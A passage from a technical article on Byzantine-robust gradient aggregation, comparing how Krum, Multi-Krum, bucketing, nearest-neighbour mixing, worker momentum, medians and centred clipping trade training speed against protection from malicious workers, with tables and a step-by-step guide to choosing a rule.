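The published benchmarks cannot show how much the aggregation rule affected Covenant-72B's performance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues say that these comparisons are not fully controlled, since the models differ in their data and training methods, and LLaMA-2-70B trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

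### Observed and predicted slowdowns

Noise can slow Krum by any factor from 1 to n − f compared with averaging the honest workers' gradients. If there is no attack and the baseline averages all workers' gradients, the upper limit is n. The table compares the limit for each test with the reported result.

| Test | Gradients kept, and averaged by the baseline | Largest slowdown from noise | Result |
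|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, batch size 3, no attack (Blanchard and colleagues) | 1 and 20 | 20 | Clearly slower |
| Krum, batch size 20, attacked (Blanchard and colleagues) | 1 and n | n | Equal error at step 500 |
| Multi-Krum, spambase, attacked (Blanchard and colleagues) | 13 or 14 and 20 | 1.5 | As efficient as averaging |
| Multi-Krum, CIFAR-10, no attack (Damaskinos and colleagues) | 13 and 19 | 1.5 | 1.11 times the training time |
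| Krum, tweets, crude outliers (Yang and Imam) | 1 and 52 | 52 | Slightly lower accuracy |
| Gauntlet, 72 billion parameters (Lidin and colleagues) | 16.9 and 24.4 | 1.4 | Not measured |

None of the results exceeds its limit, and Krum's are mostly far below theirs. The limit applies only when the noise scale is much larger than the honest workers' combined batch size, which is rare with small datasets and early in training. In the running example, Krum's slowdown would approach 20 only at a noise scale of tens of thousands, which is typical of ImageNet but probably not of spambase.

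Training at the clients further reduces the number of extra rounds Krum needs. In the MNIST runs of Yang and Imam, each client had about 600 images and went through them five times before sending an update. That update is about as precise as a gradient from 600 to 3,000 examples. At a noise scale of 800, Krum would need only 1.3 to 2.3 times as many rounds as averaging the updates of 52 clients, instead of 52 times as many.

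Final accuracy also understates the differences. In the imbalanced MNIST test with shared data, Krum's final accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of averaging, but Krum made 1.7 times as many errors. Using the same learning rate for every rule also hides part of the gap when that rate is too low for averaging.

Bias can harm training more than noise alone can. Malkani's hospital runs had six participants, so noise could slow Krum by at most a factor of six when there was no attack. But if Krum never selects a centre whose images differ from the others', extra training steps will not teach the model what those images contain.

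## Recovering the lost efficiency

A server can avoid most of Krum's slowdown without giving up protection. The remedies below start with changing one setting and end with replacing the rule. Step counts are for a noise scale of 800, 32 examples per worker and S_min = 1,000. Under these conditions, Krum needs 26,000 steps, and averaging the gradients of 20 honest workers needs 2,250. The running example assumes isotropic noise.

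### Keeping more gradients

Keeping m gradients instead of one divides the noise in an update by m, provided the gradients kept are honest. Most of the gain comes from the first few added gradients. The number of steps falls to 6,000 with five gradients, 3,083 with 12, and 2,389 with 18.

A high m is dangerous if the server underestimates the number of malicious workers. Suppose five of the 25 workers are malicious, but the server assumes f = 2 and keeps m = n − f = 23 gradients. Every average then includes at least three malicious vectors, and one very distant vector can control it. With m = 18 and the same wrong f, the server would still exclude all five malicious vectors if they were crude outliers, because the 20 honest gradients would have lower scores. The server should therefore base m on a pessimistic estimate of the number of malicious workers. With f = 5 and m = 12, it would exclude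 crude outliers even if 12 of the 25 workers sent them, and it would need only 37 per cent more steps than with m = 20.

A small increase in m speeds up training but does not improve the proven guarantee. Bareilles and colleagues' upper bound on Multi-Krum's robustness coefficient stays at Krum's level until m reaches about 0.17n, even when the share of malicious workers is negligible.

### Larger batches

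For Krum to match the average of n − f honest gradients, each worker must use n − f times as many examples. In the running example, this means 640 examples instead of 32. Krum then needs 2,250 steps, the same number as the honest average, but the 20 honest workers process 28.8 million examples instead of 1.44 million. Because the larger batch reduces the number of steps but not the total computation, it makes sense when communication takes up most of each step and the workers would otherwise be idle.

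Larger batches also leave attackers less room, because the distance at which a malicious vector can still win shrinks with the noise.

Yang and colleagues calculate that the best batch size under a fixed budget also grows with the noise. If the variance of a single example's gradient doubles, the best batch size rises by 59 per cent. Their formula gives a best batch size of zero when no worker is malicious, but they warn against following it in that case because tiny batches waste communication and leave processors underused.

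They also found that existing robust methods lose accuracy with large batches even without an attack. To address this, they divide the aggregated vector by its length, so that the learning rate alone determines how far the parameters move. This did about as well as existing methods when faulty workers reversed their gradients, and better against deliberately crafted attacks.

### Bucketing

Bucketing, as used by Karimireddy and colleagues, randomly shuffles the n gradients, divides them into buckets of s, and passes each bucket's average to the existing rule. If every worker in a bucket is honest, the average has 1/s of the variance of a single gradient. But one malicious worker contaminates its whole bucket, so the malicious share of the rule's inputs can grow by a factor of s.

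Suppose there are 24 workers, of whom f = 2 may be malicious, and the server averages their gradients in buckets of s = 3. This gives eight buckets, at most two of them contaminated. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 = 7 inputs, so it can still tolerate f = 2, and it scores each bucket by its distances to its four nearest neighbours. If Krum selects an honest bucket, its error is V/3 instead of V, and the slowdown relative to averaging the 22 honest gradients falls from a factor of 12.2 to 4.4. The server also calculates 28 distances instead of 276.

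The malicious share rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Karimireddy and colleagues prove their result for Krum only when this share is below 1/4, so their formula would give s = 2 here. The robustness proof by Allouah and colleagues requires only an honest majority among the buckets, so it also covers s = 3.

Bucketing can also reduce the harm from an attack, because each malicious vector has only a third of the weight in its bucket. Suppose both malicious workers send the true gradient plus the same harmful offset. Plain Krum can select one of their vectors if the squared offset is at most 1.1V. If the two vectors land in different buckets, the limit rises to 1.67V, but only a third of the offset reaches the output, so the squared shift is at most 0.19V.

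Bucketing does not work well in the running example because there are too many possible attackers. With s = 3, five malicious workers could contaminate five of the nine buckets, a majority. With s = 2 there are 13 buckets, the minimum for f = 5, so noise falls by half and training takes 13,500 steps. But in 48 per cent of steps the attackers land in five different pairs, and they can then shift the output by a squared distance of 1.25V, not much less than the 1.6V from the same attack on plain Krum.

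Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing with s = 2 on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them malicious. In their "mimic" attack, all five copy one honest worker, which gives that worker's data too much influence. When the workers held different digits, bucketing raised Krum's accuracy from 37.3 to 53.2 per cent, still far below the 92.7 per cent of plain averaging. Without malicious workers, it raised Krum's accuracy from 89.9 to 93.3 per cent.

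### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces variance only on average over the random shuffles, so an unlucky partition can leave the rule poorly protected against corrupted gradients. Their alternative is deterministic.

1. For each vector, find its n − f nearest vectors, counting itself.
2. Replace the vector with the average of that group.
3. Run Krum, or another robust rule, on the n mixed vectors.

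Krum still outputs one vector, but in the running example that vector is an average of 20 gradients. When every worker is honest, its error is about V/20, because in a million dimensions almost every subset of 20 gives an equally precise average. Krum's efficiency rises from 0.04 to 0.80, the same as Multi-Krum's with m = 20.

The result is even better if five workers send crude outliers. The 20 vectors nearest to any honest gradient are then the 20 honest gradients, so mixing replaces each of them with the exact average of all 20. Krum gives this average a score of zero and outputs it.

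Attackers do more damage by staying close to the honest gradients. Suppose all five attackers send the honest average plus the same offset. If the squared offset is below about 1.05V, their vectors are nearer to each honest gradient than other honest gradients are, so every mixed vector includes all five. The squared distance from the output to the honest average is then at most 0.075V. With a larger offset, the honest workers' groups exclude the attackers and the error drops to zero. With the most damaging offset for each rule, the same attack moves the output of Multi-Krum with m = 20 by a squared distance of 0.11V and that of plain Krum by 1.6V.

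The general guarantee is weaker than these figures suggest. Let ρ be the robustness coefficient of the rule that follows the mixing.

1. The n − f vectors nearest to an honest gradient and the n − f honest vectors differ in at most f members.
2. It follows that the squared distance between the averages of these two sets is at most 4f/(n − f) times the mean squared distance from that gradient to the honest vectors.
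3. The mean squared distance between honest vectors is twice their spread. The honest workers' mixed vectors are therefore, on average, within a squared distance of 8f/(n − f) times the spread from the honest average.
4. Adding the error of the final rule gives a new coefficient of at most (8f/(n − f))·(ρ + 1).

For 1,000 workers and f = 10, the formula gives 0.56, while plain Krum's coefficient is at least 1.02. But in the running example it gives 17.6, which is worse than plain Krum's bound of 7.8. Mixing improves Krum's proven bound only when fewer than about one in ten workers are malicious.

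Mixing, like Krum, takes time proportional to dn². A server that runs Krum afterwards can calculate the distances between the mixed vectors from the inner products of the original gradients, then form only the average that Krum selects instead of all n. With 1,000 workers, it would still have to compute 499,500 inner products between different gradients at every step.

*Fault Tolerant ML* (Dahan and Levy, 2024) avoids the pairwise comparisons. Its method first runs any robust rule, uses the output as an anchor, and averages the n − f received vectors nearest to it. This adds about as much work as ordinary averaging, plus sorting n distances. The saving disappears if the anchor comes from Krum, which needs the pairwise distances anyway, so a large system should choose the anchor with a rule that needs less computation. With Krum as the anchor, the method is the version of Multi-Krum that Yang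 and Imam tested. Step 2 of the argument above gives a coefficient of at most (4f/(n − f))·(ρ + 1), half the bound for mixing.

Allouah and colleagues compared bucketing and mixing on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them malicious, and very different data at each worker. All runs used worker momentum. The table gives the highest accuracy reached in 800 steps under the most damaging of five attacks. Training without malicious workers reached 98.0 per cent.

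| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

These figures measure robustness more than speed. The best evidence on speed comes from the CIFAR-10 runs with two malicious workers that swapped labels. When the workers' data were similar, every rule with mixing trained almost exactly as fast as averaging did without an attack, while rules with bucketing trained more slowly, especially Krum.

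### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, each worker sends a running average of its own gradients instead of the latest one. At step t it computes

Mₜ = β·Mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·Gₜ,

where β is between 0 and 1. If the gradient changes slowly, the noise in M has variance V(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is V/19 for β = 0.9. An attacker's constant offset does not average out in this way, so it becomes easier to detect. Against plain Krum, the worst squared error in the running example falls from about 2V to 0.1V.

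At a single step, this makes one worker's vector as precise as an average of 19 without momentum, but averaging benefits from momentum too. Each gradient's noise also carries into later steps, because the gradient enters successive running averages with weights 1 − β, (1 − β)β, (1 − β)β² and so on, which add up to 1. If Krum selected the same worker throughout, the total noise in the parameters after many steps would therefore be the same as without momentum.

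Momentum recovers some of the discarded gradients when Krum switches between workers, because a worker that Krum passes over now may be selected a few steps later, with a vector that still contains its earlier gradients. If Krum chose at random among 20 honest workers at every step, the long-run noise per step would be 0.1V for β = 0.9. But Krum tends to select the same worker for several steps, because a vector with unusually little noise stays that way for a while. A rough calculation that allows for this gives 0.2V, compared with 0.05V for the average over the honest workers. Krum would then need about 6,000 steps instead of 26,000. The gain largely disappears if one worker's data cause Krum to select it most of the time, as happened in Malkani's hospital runs.

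In the convergence bound of Allouah and colleagues, the number of steps due to noise under worker momentum is proportional to 6ρ + 1/(n − f). The honest average has ρ = 0, but Krum's ρ is at least 1.5 in the running example, so better averaging over time cannot make up for a large ρ.

Momentum and a robust rule work best together. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, tested both on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 against four attacks, and found that each alone did poorly against some of the attacks. They prove convergence for any rule whose output differs from the honest average by at most λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors. For 25 workers and f = 5, their λ is 2.2 for a variant of Krum and 0.5 for minimum-diameter averaging, and no rule can have a λ below 0.25.

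Momentum requires tuning because the best β and learning rate depend on the noise, the share of malicious workers and the aggregation rule. Dahan and Levy propose a double form of momentum whose learning rate depends only on the smoothness of the loss, but their guarantee covers only convex problems. Momentum also requires workers to take part regularly, since a phone that joins one round in a hundred has only outdated gradients to average.

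### Rules that never select whole gradients

Several robust rules use some information from every worker, among them the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the vectors). The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Centred clipping limits each vector's deviation from a reference point, usually the previous update, to a radius τ and averages the resulting vectors.

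The table compares them with the selecting rules in the running example. The attack column assumes that five malicious workers all send the honest average plus the same offset, with its size and direction chosen to do the most harm to each rule. Errors are in units of V, and server time omits constants.

| Rule | Squared error, no attack | Efficiency | Squared distance from honest average, attack | Server time |
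|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.6 | dn² |
| Multi-Krum, m = 20 | 0.050 | 0.80 | 0.11 | dn² |
| Mixing, then Krum | 0.050 | 0.80 | 0.075 | dn² |
| Trimmed mean | 0.046 | 0.87 | 0.17 | dn log n |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.062 | 0.65 | 0.12 | dn |
| Geometric median | 0.040 | above 0.999 | 0.063 | dn + d/(accuracy)² |
| Centred clipping | 0.040 | 1 | about 0.05 | dn |

The geometric median loses almost no efficiency because it is a weighted average in which each vector's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the result. In a million dimensions, the honest vectors are all nearly the same distance from the result, so their weights are nearly equal. Schwank and Drton (2025), in *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions*, prove that the distance between a distribution's mean and its geometric median vanishes as the dimension grows, provided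 that the coordinates do not depend on each other too strongly. This suggests that the geometric median also has little bias.

If τ is slightly larger than the honest deviations, centred clipping leaves honest gradients unchanged and so has an efficiency of 1. Each attacker can shift the result by at most τ/25. The right τ depends on the noise, which the server does not know in advance and which may change during training. In practice the choice may matter less, because Karimireddy and colleagues found similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 with τ at 0.1, 10 and 1,000.

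Crude outliers have no effect on Krum, but they affect the trimmed mean and both medians. If the five malicious values are the highest in a coordinate, the trimmed mean drops them along with the five lowest honest values. The mean of the remaining 15 honest values is on average 0.4 standard deviations too high. Every vector pulls on the geometric median with equal force, however distant it is. These errors are smaller than Krum's noise but are always in the same direction, so more training does not remove them.

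The Gaussian figures are a poor guide when workers hold different data. In the MNIST tests of Karimireddy and colleagues without malicious workers, the geometric median reached 98.6 per cent accuracy when all workers drew from the same images. When each worker held different digits, it reached only 82.6 per cent, worse than Krum. Differences between digits lie in a few directions, so the condition in the theorem of Schwank and Drton does not hold. Bucketing in pairs raised the geometric median's accuracy on different digits to 97.3 per cent. Centred clipping reached 98.8 per cent in both settings without bucketing.

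Although the coordinate-wise median has much higher Gaussian efficiency than Krum, it did slightly worse even with shared data, at 97.7 against 97.95 per cent. A likely reason is that the classes were very unequal, which skews the values in individual coordinates.

### When plain averaging is enough

A malicious worker can control a plain average only if it can send any vector it likes, which some realistic attackers cannot do. For example, a user who deliberately marks spam as legitimate corrupts the training labels, but the user's software still calculates and sends a genuine gradient.

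Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. Let δ be the share of poisoned workers and A the largest distance between a poisoned worker's expected gradient and the true gradient. The poisoned workers shift the average by at most δA. Peng and colleagues show that for softmax regression, a simple classifier, A has an upper limit that depends on the input features, no matter how many labels are wrong.

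Let H be the largest distance between an honest worker's expected gradient and the true gradient. Peng and colleagues prove that, on some problems, any algorithm that cannot identify the poisoned workers is left with a squared gradient of order δ²·min(A², H²). Plain averaging matches this limit when the workers' data differ so much that H is about as large as A. With one worker in five poisoned, and ignoring constant factors, the remaining error is 0.04H² for averaging, 0.11H² for the trimmed mean, 0.2H² for centred clipping and 0.25H² for FABA.

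Peng and colleagues ran experiments with ten workers, one of them poisoned, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When each worker held a single class, averaging was the most accurate method, although every method was less accurate than training without an attack. When all workers had similar data, averaging was clearly the worst for softmax regression. The case for averaging therefore depends on workers having very different data as well as on the attacker being weak. They did not test Krum, but Yang and Imam's label-swapping test, in which only averaging worked, supports the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Shejwalkar and colleagues that found averaging robust in production federated learning, where fewer than 0.1 per cent of workers are poisoned.

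None of this protects against a worker that modifies its software and sends an arbitrary vector.

### Choosing a remedy

1. Decide what a malicious worker can send. If it can only corrupt labels, and the workers' data differ greatly, use the plain average.
2. Measure the noise scale. If it is no larger than one worker's batch, Krum takes at most about twice as many steps as the honest average, and a better rule saves little time. If it is larger, use a rule that averages many gradients.
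3. Set f to the largest plausible number of malicious workers, and never keep more than n − f gradients. If f/n is well below 10 per cent, bucketing is a cheap improvement to an existing Krum system. If f/n is closer to 20 per cent, use Multi-Krum or mixing instead.
4. Compare the workers' data. If they are similar, Multi-Krum with m = n − f is the simplest choice. If they differ, use mixing, or try centred clipping.
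5. Check the server's budget. If n² comparisons take too long, use centred clipping, or average the n − f vectors nearest to a cheap anchor such as the coordinate-wise median.
6. Add worker momentum if the same workers take part in every step, and tune the learning rate again.
7. Multiply the attack error in the table by V, and by (1 − β)/(1 + β) if the workers use momentum. If the result is larger than the target for the squared gradient, increase b or β.

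In the running example, workers can send anything, so plain averaging can't be used. Krum is slow because the noise scale of 800 is 25 times one worker's batch size. Bucketing is unsuitable because f/n is 20 per cent, which is too high. The workers have similar data, and computing 300 distances per step is practical, so both Multi-Krum with m = 20 and mixing followed by Krum are suitable. Either needs about 2,250 steps if the malicious workers send crude outliers.

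They also need momentum, because a careful attacker can cause a squared error of 0.11 with Multi-Krum or 0.075 with mixing, and both exceed the target of 0.04 for the squared gradient. With β = 0.9, these errors fall to about 0.006 and 0.004. Plain Krum with the same momentum would still allow an error of 0.084, about twice the target. Mixing is the better choice if the workers' data may later diverge. Otherwise, they can use Multi-Krum, which is easier to install because many libraries already include it.
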